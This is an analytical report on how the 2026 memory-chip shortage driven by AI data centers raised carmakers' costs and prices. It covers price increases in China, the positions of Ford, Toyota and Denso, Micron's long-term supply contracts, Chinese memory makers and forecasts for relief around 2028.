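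They wouldn't have lost that much in the first half, because prices were still rising and some contracts were still in force. The price war and falling sales had also squeezed their margins. In October, retail sales were 27.1% lower than a year earlier, at 1.6 million cars. Yicai Global calls these "conventional" cars, which suggests petrol models, but only about 530,000 petrol cars were sold in April, so the October figure almost certainly covers the whole market.

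The vice president of a large carmaker told Yicai Global that if costs rose by 5,000 yuan per car, a company selling 300,000 cars a year would pay another 1.5 billion yuan. At the margin used above, that company would earn about 600 million yuan before the increase, so it would have to raise prices or cut other costs to avoid a loss.

Some carmakers have tried to cut other costs. All About Industries reports that Chery was replacing the copper in its wiring harnesses with aluminum, which is lighter and cheaper. A saving like this can offset the higher cost of memory without raising car prices or reducing profits, but Chery could have made it even if memory had stayed cheap, so the shortage still leaves the company worse off.

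### The price increases of spring 2026

In the spring, several Chinese carmakers tried to recover some of the cost from buyers. The table lists the increases with known amounts.

| Company | What became more expensive | Increase | When | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chery | Top version of the Exeed ET5 | 5,000 yuan | March | Memory chips |
| BYD | Sea Lion 06 EV | 6,000 yuan | Early spring | Chip costs and updates to the car |
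| BYD | God's Eye B option | 2,100 yuan | May 1 | Memory hardware |
| Changan Nevo | Lidar version of the Q07 | 3,000 yuan | Announced April 30 | Chip costs |
| More than ten makers of electric and hybrid cars | Various models | Usually 2,000–6,000 yuan | By about May | Component costs, including memory |

The Chery and Sea Lion figures come from All About Industries. The last row comes from the state broadcaster CCTV, as reported by TrendForce, and includes companies that reduced discounts without changing list prices. Losing a 3,000-yuan discount costs a buyer as much as a 3,000-yuan price increase.

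Most of these amounts are larger than the 1,470 yuan that memory probably added to the cost of a typical Chinese-built car. They are closer to the 3,000 to 5,000 yuan that Nio's chief executive, William Li, gave for high-end electric cars. Carmakers may have raised prices mainly on well-equipped models, which would fit the examples from Chery, Changan and BYD. They were probably also trying to recover the cost of lithium and metals.

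Accounts differ on which carmaker raised prices first. *Automotive memory and LFP material costs surge, impact seen with Chinese automakers* (Huang, 2026) cites industry sources who said that BYD led in May and fifteen other carmakers followed. But Chery had raised the price of the ET5 in March, and BYD's Sea Lion had already become more expensive.

The accounts are consistent if Chery raised a price before BYD did, but BYD was the first to start a wave of increases. Chery's increase applied to only one version of one model. BYD is the market leader, and Changan followed two days after BYD's notice. The accounts also give different numbers of companies, but CCTV counted in about May and Huang's sources in late June, by which time more companies could have joined.

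Many of the increases then failed. Huang reports that Tesla made effective price cuts and other brands held their prices, which drew buyers away from the companies that had raised theirs. Many of those companies quickly reversed course with disguised price cuts. These could include a cheap loan, a free option or a larger payment for the buyer's old car, all of which leave the higher list price in place, so list prices from that period probably overstate what buyers paid.

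This account relies on unnamed industry sources and gives no amounts, so it is better evidence that many price increases failed than of how much buyers saved. It matches the numerical example above, in which raising prices costs a carmaker money if its rivals don't follow.

Tesla did not raise its prices, even though S&P Global ranks it among the heaviest users of DRAM per vehicle, so a shared cost is not enough to push up every carmaker's prices. Tesla seems to have valued the extra sales more than the lost margin.

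BYD's option price lasted longer, probably because an option is easier to reprice than a car. Buyers see the car's list price first and compare it with other brands' prices. A carmaker that adds 2,100 yuan to every car risks losing buyers, including those who don't care about driver assistance.

TrendForce, citing the Chinese technology site IThome, reports that discounts on petrol cars grew while prices of many electric and hybrid models rose. Even with the discounts, retail sales of petrol cars in April were 37% lower than a year earlier. Petrol cars need memory too, but with demand falling, their makers had almost no chance of passing a higher memory cost on to buyers.

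By mid-July, carmakers seem to have accepted this. *AI memory squeeze pushes automakers to shield supply chains* (Huang, 2026) described them as absorbing higher costs and trying to protect their supply.

### Ford and Toyota

Ford is a useful comparison for GM because it sells similar vehicles in the same market and reports its costs similarly. In July, Ford's chief financial officer, Sherry House, forecast "commodity headwinds of just above $2 billion" for 2026. She didn't mention memory in her prepared remarks on Ford's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026).

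On October 28, Ford raised the estimate to nearly $2.5 billion. This time it listed chips among the causes, along with copper, steel and fuel, according to the Austrian business magazine trend's *Ford übertrifft Gewinnerwartungen im Q3* (2026). House expected the memory shortage to raise chip prices moderately in 2026 and by more in 2027 and beyond, according to 金融界's *大宗商品成本逆风加码至 25 亿美元，福特汽车(F.US) Q3 核心利润仍逆势微升4%，上调全年指引下限* (2026).

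"Moderately" doesn't fit a year in which the price of standard DRAM chips rose about sixfold, so Ford probably wasn't yet paying market prices. Its contracts may have protected it, or its suppliers may have been bearing the cost, as Denso did for its customers. Either way, much of the increase would reach Ford only in 2027. The company expects another $2 billion of added costs that year from commodities, chips and shipping, according to 东方财富网's *福特汽车预计：2027年将因大宗商品、芯片和航运因素面临20亿美元的逆风* (2026). Like GM, it hasn't said how much of that is due to memory.

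Ford's higher prices recovered little of its added costs in the third quarter. Whiston (2026) reports in *Ford Earnings*, an analysis for the investment research firm Morningstar, that higher prices added $100 million to Ford's profit compared with a year earlier. Commodities, the launch of a new factory line for its Super Duty trucks and investment in electric vehicles together reduced profit by $700 million.

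Even that $100 million probably had little to do with memory. Ford's electric-vehicle division gained $200 million from pricing, so pricing in the rest of the company must have cut profit by about $100 million. In July, House had linked lower incentives on electric vehicles to looser US regulations. Under strict emissions rules, a carmaker may discount electric vehicles heavily to sell enough of them, and it can stop when the rules loosen. If looser rules also explain the third-quarter gain, buyers of electric Fords paid more because policy changed.

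Ford could afford to absorb the cost. Its adjusted profit grew slightly in the quarter, to $2.7 billion, and it raised the lower end of its forecast for the year from $10 billion to $10.5 billion. In July, it had raised the midpoint of that forecast by $1 billion, thanks to higher prices and sales of more profitable models. GM also raised its profit forecast while its costs were rising.

Toyota also had other gains to set against higher costs. On November 5, it raised its profit forecast for the year by 15%. Tuoi Tre News' *Toyota posts profit surge and lifts annual outlook as hybrid sales shine* (2026) credits a weaker yen and strong demand for hybrids, which earn higher margins. The article also reports that quarterly profit rose for the first time in six quarters, whereas ABC News' *Toyota raises profit projection for the year as sales hold up* (2026) reports that it fell by 19%. The first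 article is probably referring to operating profit and the second to net profit, which also includes taxes, investments and currency effects.

Denso's profit fell partly because of memory costs, but Toyota, its largest customer, raised its forecast a few days later. This is consistent with the supplier paying first. Toyota may still have paid some of the cost, since a weaker yen could easily offset an extra $100 or $200 per car in its results. Toyota should pay more of the cost after the two companies next negotiate prices.

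### What has happened to car prices?

If carmakers had passed most of the cost on, average car prices should have risen slightly. An extra $200 is 0.4% of the price of a $50,000 car.

Prices in the United States have risen by about that much or slightly more. In July, House raised Ford's forecast for the 2026 rise in US industry prices by half a percentage point, to 0.5%. By October the forecast was roughly 1%, according to Whiston. Whiston describes it as a forecast for Ford's own prices, but it probably covers the whole US industry, as the July forecast did. GM forecast in July that its own North American prices would rise by about 0.5%.

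On a $50,000 car, 1% is $500, which is more than the added cost of memory in an ordinary model. The forecast also rose during the year, as memory became more expensive. But several other factors could also have raised car prices over the same period.

Tariffs are a much larger cost than memory for US carmakers. GM's expected tariff bill for 2025 was more than ten times the central estimate of its extra spending on memory in 2026. A carmaker may recover such a cost over several model years, so some of this year's price increases could be a response to last year's tariffs. Metal and freight costs have also risen, and Ford and GM report them in the same total as chip costs.

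Low stocks of vehicles can also push prices up. Ford now aims to keep 50 to just over 60 days' supply of F-150 pickups, down from 80 to 100 in the past. Whiston notes that Ford may lose some sales this way but that it supports the truck's price. Smaller discounts on the F-150 may therefore be a result of that decision.

The usual measures of car prices can't separate these causes. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index for new vehicles tracks the prices of comparable vehicles and adjusts for changes in quality. If a carmaker adds a better driver-assistance system and charges more for it, the index should leave out the part of the increase that pays for the improvement. If an unchanged car costs more because of memory, the index should include the whole increase, but it wouldn't show whether memory, steel or a tariff was responsible.

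An average transaction price is the average of what buyers paid, so it can change even if no car becomes more expensive. Off-road models and versions made up 25% of Ford's US sales in the second quarter, up more than four percentage points from a year earlier. If each additional one sold for $10,000 more than the vehicle it replaced, the shift alone would have raised Ford's average price by over $400, twice the central estimate for memory in an ordinary car.

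Average car prices in China have fallen while memory prices have risen. According to Yicai Global, the average retail price of an electric or plug-in hybrid car fell from 184,000 yuan in 2023 to 154,000 in October 2026, a drop of 16%. The 30,000-yuan fall is about twenty times the probable increase in the cost of memory per car.

The memory shortage hasn't made the average electric or hybrid car in China more expensive than it was in 2023. But the comparison covers almost three years and can't show whether prices rose for a few weeks in the spring. It also doesn't separate discounts from a shift toward smaller cars. Prices might have fallen further without the shortage, in which case buyers have still paid for some of it.

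Other costs were also rising in China. Li listed lithium, aluminum, copper, plastics and tires alongside memory in Gasgoo's *Price Hike Notices Keep Coming as Auto Industry Hits a Cost Wall* (2026). More than 60 tire companies had announced price increases since September, mostly of 2% to 5%, and rubber was at a nine-year high. On October 8, the plastics maker Kingfa raised most of its prices by 1,500 to 2,500 yuan per ton. If a car contains 200 kilograms of these plastics, an increase of 2,000 yuan per ton adds 400 yuan to its cost, more than a quarter of the central estimate for memory.

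A better test would compare versions of the same car that differ mainly in how much memory they need. Metals, tires and freight affect both versions about equally, so a wider price gap would suggest that the electronics were the cause. The increases on BYD's option and on the lidar version of Changan's Q07 are the closest examples so far. They can't isolate memory completely, because the more expensive version also has a lidar sensor and a more powerful processor, whose costs change too.

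## How are carmakers securing memory, and when might prices ease?

Carmakers are securing memory mainly by signing multi-year contracts with chip makers. These contracts make plants less likely to run out of chips, and some may limit further price increases, but they don't return prices to 2025 levels. Most forecasters expect memory to stay scarce through 2027, with some relief in 2028 at the earliest.

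### Long-term supply agreements

GM's agreement with Micron covers low-power DRAM, NAND flash for storage, and NOR flash, a small and durable type that usually holds the code a computer needs to start up. Micron (2026) announced the agreement on July 1 without giving a price, quantity or end date.

GM's agreement with Micron is one of 16 "strategic customer agreements" that Micron had signed by late June. In March, Micron told investors that these agreements differ from its older long-term ones because they contain specific commitments over several years. The terms Micron described for the group give some idea of what GM agreed to.

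The call transcript in Micron's *MU Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026) describes the agreements as "take-or-pay", meaning a customer must pay for a set volume even if it needs less. Fortune (2026) describes all 16 as five-year contracts, but Micron said on the call that its automotive agreements generally last three years, so GM's probably ends around 2029.

The largest agreements generally set a minimum price and cap prices at about their level in the second quarter of 2026. Several others either fix the price or have no price terms, in which case the customer pays the market price. Micron can calculate a minimum revenue for 14 of the 16 agreements, so only two seem to have no price terms. Nine of the 16 customers are in the car industry, and at least seven of those presumably have a fixed price or a price range. GM hasn't said which terms it has.

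Contract prices for DRAM rose about 40% in the third quarter, and TrendForce expected them to rise another 10% to 15% in the fourth. If automotive memory prices followed the same path, a customer with a cap at the second-quarter price would be paying 35% to 38% less than the market price by the end of the year, but still several times the 2025 price.

Micron said that if the market falls, its minimum prices would keep its gross margin well above the peak of any earlier cycle. Krish Sankar, an analyst at TD Cowen, put that peak at slightly over 60%. Micron's gross margin in the spring quarter was about 85%, so memory sold for $100 cost about $15 to make. To earn a 62% margin, Micron would need to charge about $40, so the minimum is probably above 40% of the spring price. Sankar estimated a minimum of $700 for a server module that was selling for $1,500, or nearly half, but Micron's chief executive,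 Sanjay Mehrotra, wouldn't discuss specific prices.

If an automotive agreement has a similar minimum, and the customer signed when memory cost five times its old price, the customer will pay at least twice the old price until the agreement ends, even if the market price collapses.

Take-or-pay terms also shift some of the risk of weak car sales to the carmaker. Suppose it commits to buying $200 million of memory a year, enough for a million cars at $200 per car. If it builds only 800,000 cars, it pays $250 per car for memory, unless it can store the remaining chips for later.

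Micron (2026) then announced on July 6 that it would supply memory and storage for Ford's next vehicles under a long-term agreement. On July 16, Micron (2026) added Qualcomm, which designs processors for cars, and the parts suppliers Visteon, Harman, Joynext, Denso, Astemo and Hyundai Mobis. Including GM and Ford, the total is nine companies, which matches the number of automotive customers among the original 16.

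The suppliers' agreements also help carmakers, because much of a car's memory comes inside electronic units from companies like Denso. Micron said these agreements gave more certainty about both supply and pricing, while its announcement with GM mentioned only supply. But a supplier with a capped price doesn't have to pass the saving on to the carmaker.

Micron's accounts suggest that the commitments were modest at first. The agreements it signed in the spring quarter guaranteed it at least $5 billion, including about $1.8 billion over the following 12 months. Chief financial officer Mark Murphy said these were some of the smaller, automotive agreements. Micron's automotive and embedded unit had sales of about $18.5 billion a year at its spring rate, so the $1.8 billion equaled only about a tenth of the unit's annual sales. Actual purchases should be higher because the guarantee assumes the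 lowest price and volume. Micron may also have signed other automotive customers after the quarter ended.

Micron has a strong reason to lock in prices near their current level. The unit's gross margin rose from 26% to 79% in a year, according to Micron (2026). If its chip mix and production costs had stayed the same, its average price would have risen to about three and a half times its earlier level.

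Small carmakers may find such agreements hard to get. Micron expected $22 billion in cash deposits and other financial guarantees from customers under its first 16 agreements. It didn't say how much would come from the car industry, but a company with almost no profit would struggle to pay a deposit and commit to three years of purchases.

### Could Chinese memory fill the gap?

China's main memory makers are ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which makes DRAM, and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes mostly NAND flash. They could give Chinese carmakers another source of memory fairly soon, but are unlikely to help carmakers elsewhere much before 2028.

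Accounts differ on how much automotive memory CXMT already sells. In February, S&P Global's *AI-driven DRAM shortages strain automakers* (2026) reported that CXMT had no DRAM that met AEC-Q100, the standard stress test for chips in cars. S&P Global thought a meaningful supply for cars was unlikely before 2028. By May, S&P Global reported that CXMT had begun to increase production of automotive-grade DRAM. In November, Yicai Global named CXMT as one of three major suppliers of such memory, alongside Samsung and Micron.

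CXMT probably made real progress during the year. But Yicai Global's list leaves out SK Hynix, one of the three companies that make most automotive DRAM, so it is weak evidence that CXMT now ranks among the leaders. "Automotive-grade" can also mean different things. A Chinese carmaker may accept a chip after its own tests, while a foreign one would insist on AEC-Q100.

CXMT's memory may not be cheaper, since Yicai Global includes the company among the big suppliers that charge the same prices worldwide. In that case, buying from CXMT would make a carmaker's supply more secure without lowering its costs.

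CXMT is building a factory in Shanghai with two to three times the capacity of its base in Hefei. YMTC plans to use about half of a new plant in Wuhan for DRAM. S&P Global expects most of the new Chinese DRAM to go first into phones, other electronics and possibly data centers. This could help carmakers indirectly, because Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would lose some Chinese customers and have wafers to spare. But cloud companies want those wafers too, so the benefit depends on how much carmakers are willing to pay.

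Certification takes 18 months to three years, so a carmaker that began testing a new supplier's chips in July 2026 would finish between January 2028 and July 2029.

US policy is another obstacle. The Pentagon keeps a list of companies that it links to China's military. In February 2026, an updated version that dropped the memory makers CXMT and YMTC and added BYD briefly appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The government withdrew the update on February 13, so the two memory makers remained on the list. The list doesn't stop private companies from buying their chips, but S&P Global says US carmakers had avoided Chinese memory for political and regulatory reasons.

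A US law passed in December 2022 also restricts federal agencies from buying electronic products that contain CXMT or YMTC chips, starting in December 2027. This could affect carmakers that sell vehicles to the government.

S&P Global reported in February that carmakers and suppliers were evaluating Chinese DRAM, especially for vehicles they don't sell in the United States. A company like GM could use Chinese chips in some markets and Micron's in others, but it would have to test and maintain two versions of the same electronics.

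### South Korea's plan

South Korea's effort is at an earlier stage. According to Seo, Hyundai Mobis's proposal to 23 companies, including Samsung, covers automotive chips in general. Much of the benefit could therefore be in chips other than memory, such as processors.

The world's two largest DRAM makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean, but Hyundai has no claim on their output, since they can sell the same wafers to cloud companies. A domestic plan would secure memory only if one of them agreed to reserve some for cars, and it would lower costs only if that company also accepted less than the market price. Hyundai Mobis also has a supply agreement with Micron, a US company.

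### Designing cars that need less memory

In a car with separate computers for the cockpit and for driver assistance, each needs enough memory for its own busiest moments. A central computer can let both share one pool of memory. Suppose the cockpit needs up to 16 gigabytes and driver assistance up to 32, but together they never need more than 40. Sharing would save 8 gigabytes, or about $210 at the October contract price of standard DDR5. The carmaker would also need fewer chips.

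Safety limits how much memory a central computer can save through sharing, because software that brakes or steers must always have its memory available. In figures from Tom's Hardware, central computers use somewhat more memory than separate systems do in total. Cars with central computers tend to have more features, which can easily use up the memory saved by sharing.

A smaller AI model could save more. If a driving system could run in 32 gigabytes of memory instead of 64, as the engineer quoted by Gasgoo suggested, the carmaker would save about $830 at the same price. This would help mainly with newly designed cars, since a carmaker can't easily remove chips from a computer it has already designed and tested.

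Moving to newer memory mostly helps carmakers with supply. S&P Global found that carmakers that adopted LPDDR5-compatible processors early are less exposed to the shortage. They use the types of memory that chip makers are investing in, though not necessarily less of it. The risk is greatest for cockpit and driver-assistance systems that carmakers designed several years ago and plan to keep building through 2027 or 2028.

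Micron's factory in Manassas, Virginia, gives some customers more time to switch from older memory. It started making DRAM with a newer manufacturing process in May 2026, according to Micron's *U.S. expansion*. Its first products include DDR4, an older type that many cars still need, and Micron says the factory supports its agreement with GM.

### Selling cars with less equipment

Removing features would reduce a car's cost and the memory it needs, but S&P Global considers it one of the hardest responses. The large screens and voice assistants that use the most DRAM in the cockpit also help sell the car. Many driver-assistance features are compulsory, especially in Europe, or improve a car's safety rating. Carmakers are freer to remove automated driving, but they hope to earn money from it later through upgrades and subscriptions.

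Making a feature optional is easier than dropping it. On models where the God's Eye B package isn't standard, BYD needs the extra memory only for cars whose buyers order it.

S&P Global expects that if DRAM became scarcer, carmakers would shift production from cheap cars to expensive ones, which earn higher margins. That would protect profits but leave buyers with fewer affordable cars.

This may not be the best response to a shortage of memory in particular. Suppose a small car has 4 gigabytes of DRAM and earns $500, while a premium car has 64 gigabytes and earns $5,000. The small car earns $125 per gigabyte and the premium car only $78, so a carmaker with a fixed amount of memory would do better to build small cars. In practice the two cars often use different chips, so the carmaker can't simply move memory from one to the other. But expensive cars would have to earn much more to make up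 for the memory they use.

### Has the shortage stopped any car plants?

The shortage seems to have been mainly a price problem so far. In January, UBS warned that it could disrupt car production from the second quarter. In May, S&P Global wrote that memory was still available to buyers willing to pay more and called the situation "not a volume crisis yet". Stellantis and BMW said in July that they hadn't changed production.

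Conditions were worse in China, where carmakers faced sharper shortages as well as higher prices, Huang (2026) reported in July in *AI demand-driven memory crunch leaves smart cars exposed*. Yicai Global's November account of the Chinese industry describes rising costs and incomplete deliveries, but no plant stopping for lack of memory. Smaller carmakers may have had short, unannounced stoppages. For the large ones, UBS's warning seems to have been too pessimistic, at least about the timing.

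Weak car sales in China probably helped. Retail sales fell 22.3% in the first ten months of 2026 to 14.9 million cars, about 4.3 million fewer than a year earlier. Carmakers didn't need memory for those 4.3 million cars, although they may have exported some of them instead.

Deliveries could still become a problem in 2027. According to TrendForce data cited by Yicai Global, customers outside the cloud and AI businesses are getting only 60% to 70% of the memory they request. Their actual shortfall may be smaller, because S&P Global found in February that some customers were ordering more than they needed as a precaution. At those rates, a company that needs 100 chips would receive 90 to 105 if it ordered 150, but only 60 to 70 if it ordered 100.

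The chip shortage of 2021 disrupted car production from early on. Carmakers had canceled chip orders when the pandemic closed their plants in 2020, and chip makers gave the capacity to electronics companies. When demand for cars recovered, carmakers couldn't get enough microcontrollers, the small and often cheap chips that run functions such as brakes and windows. GM and Ford stopped plants for weeks and parked unfinished trucks until parts arrived. In September 2021, the consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that the shortage would reduce that year's vehicle production by 7.7 million.

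The two shortages affect buyers differently. Higher memory prices add perhaps $200 to the cost of an ordinary car, and the carmaker may absorb it. If plants stop, dealers run short of cars and have little reason to offer discounts, as happened in 2021. The average new car in the United States sold for $48,000 in 2025, according to Seo, who cites figures from the car-shopping site Edmunds. If a shortage of cars raised that price by 5%, buyers would pay $2,400 more, about twelve times the added cost of memory.

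### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Nearly all the forecasters have a commercial interest in the memory or car business, so the table lists that as well.

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Forecast | Main assumption | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global | May | Conditions improve toward the end of the decade | More Chinese supply and a move to newer memory | Sells forecasts to carmakers |
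| Micron | June | Supply stays tight beyond 2027 and improves gradually in 2028 | New factories take years, while AI demand keeps growing | Sells memory |
| AlixPartners, in Seo | By July | AI takes 48% of DRAM demand by 2028, up from 32% in 2025 | AI demand grows faster than other demand | Advises companies, including carmakers |
| Micron | September 30 | Supply is tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 | DRAM shipments grow by slightly over 20% a year, and demand grows faster | Sells memory |
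| CITIC Securities, in Yicai Global | By November | The shortage lasts until at least 2027, with relief unlikely before 2028 | New factories take 18 months to two years to become productive | Earns fees from investors and companies |
| TrendForce, in Yicai Global | By November | Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have already allocated most of their 2027 capacity | Cloud companies keep to their long-term contracts | Sells market data |

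Micron's forecast became gloomier over the summer. On a September call, Mehrotra said the company had no "line of sight to when supply and demand will return to balance" (Evertiq, *Memory boom*, 2026). Customers had already committed to buy more than 75% of Micron's 2027 output, and most negotiations had moved on to 2028, according to *美光电话会* (鲍奕龙, 2026), a Chinese account of the call.

Micron benefits when customers expect a long shortage, because they are more willing to sign agreements at high prices. By September it had signed 26 such agreements, which it expected to bring in more than 35% of its revenue through 2030. But Micron is also risking its own money on the forecast. It plans to invest about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027, compared with roughly $27 billion in all of fiscal 2026, and would lose heavily if demand fell just as the new factories opened.

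Other buyers could get more DRAM in 2028 than in 2025 even if AI's share rises to 48%, as AlixPartners forecasts. If DRAM shipments grow as fast as Micron expects, the industry will ship about 83% more in 2028 than in 2025. AI would then use about 2.7 times as much DRAM as in 2025, and all other uses would get about 40% more. These estimates assume that AlixPartners measures shares by the amount of memory and that supply matches demand. With that growth, carmakers could get the volume they need, but they would still have to compete with AI companies on price.

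Yu Kai, chief executive of the Chinese driving-chip company Horizon Robotics, said at a November forum that carmakers' priority in 2027 would be controlling costs, and that only those that survived the year could win in 2030. Yu was warning about competition more than forecasting memory prices. Horizon may benefit if carmakers become more cautious, since it sells processors for the cheaper driver-assistance systems they might choose.

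### When will new factories open?

Most of the large additions to Micron's output are due in 2028 or later. The next table combines its schedule with CXMT's.

| Factory | Product | Expected start |
|---|---|---|
| Micron, Manassas, Virginia | DRAM, including DDR4 | Production began in May 2026 |
| Micron, Tongluo, Taiwan | DRAM | Meaningful shipments in mid-2027 |
| Micron, Idaho, first factory | DRAM | First wafers in mid-2027 |
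| CXMT, Shanghai | DRAM | Mass production in 2027 |
| Micron, Japan, expansion | DRAM | Second half of 2028 |
| Micron, Singapore | NAND flash | Second half of 2028 |
| Micron, Idaho, second factory | DRAM | Late 2028 |
| Micron, New York, first factory | DRAM | 2030 |

A factory's first wafers don't reach cars immediately. Production takes time to build up, and carmakers may have to test chips from a new site before using them.

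CITIC's estimate of 18 months to two years looks too short for a new site in the United States. Micron broke ground in New York in January 2026 and doesn't expect wafers there until 2030. The estimate fits better where a company already has a suitable building, as Micron does in Tongluo. Schedules can also slip for non-technical reasons. A labor dispute over profit-sharing halted work on another Micron plant in Taiwan, according to *Micron's $4.5 billion Taoyuan plant construction halted amidst labor dispute* (Tom's Hardware).

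Samsung and SK Hynix together sell more than three times as much DRAM as Micron, so their expansion matters more. Micron forecasts that industry-wide shipments will grow by slightly over 20% in both 2027 and 2028, about the same rate as in 2026. If so, the new factories would only keep supply growing at its current pace, and prices would fall in 2028 only if demand grew more slowly than it has this year.

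### What could bring prices down sooner?

A cut in spending on AI data centers would lower memory prices the most. Cloud companies have multiyear agreements to buy set volumes, so they would probably cut other purchases first. Spot prices would fall before most contract prices. Customers that have been ordering extra memory as a precaution would also cancel those orders once they no longer feared a shortage, pushing prices down further.

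Demand from data centers could also fall if AI models needed less memory for the same work. But the drop might not last, because customers may use AI more if it gets cheaper.

CXMT could also expand faster than expected and take more of China's phone and PC market. That would help carmakers elsewhere only if the established memory makers lost so much business that they started competing for automotive orders again.

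If memory prices fall early, carmakers that buy at market prices would benefit first, including many of the small Chinese companies that the shortage has hurt most. A carmaker whose contract sets a minimum price might keep paying more than its rivals until about 2029.
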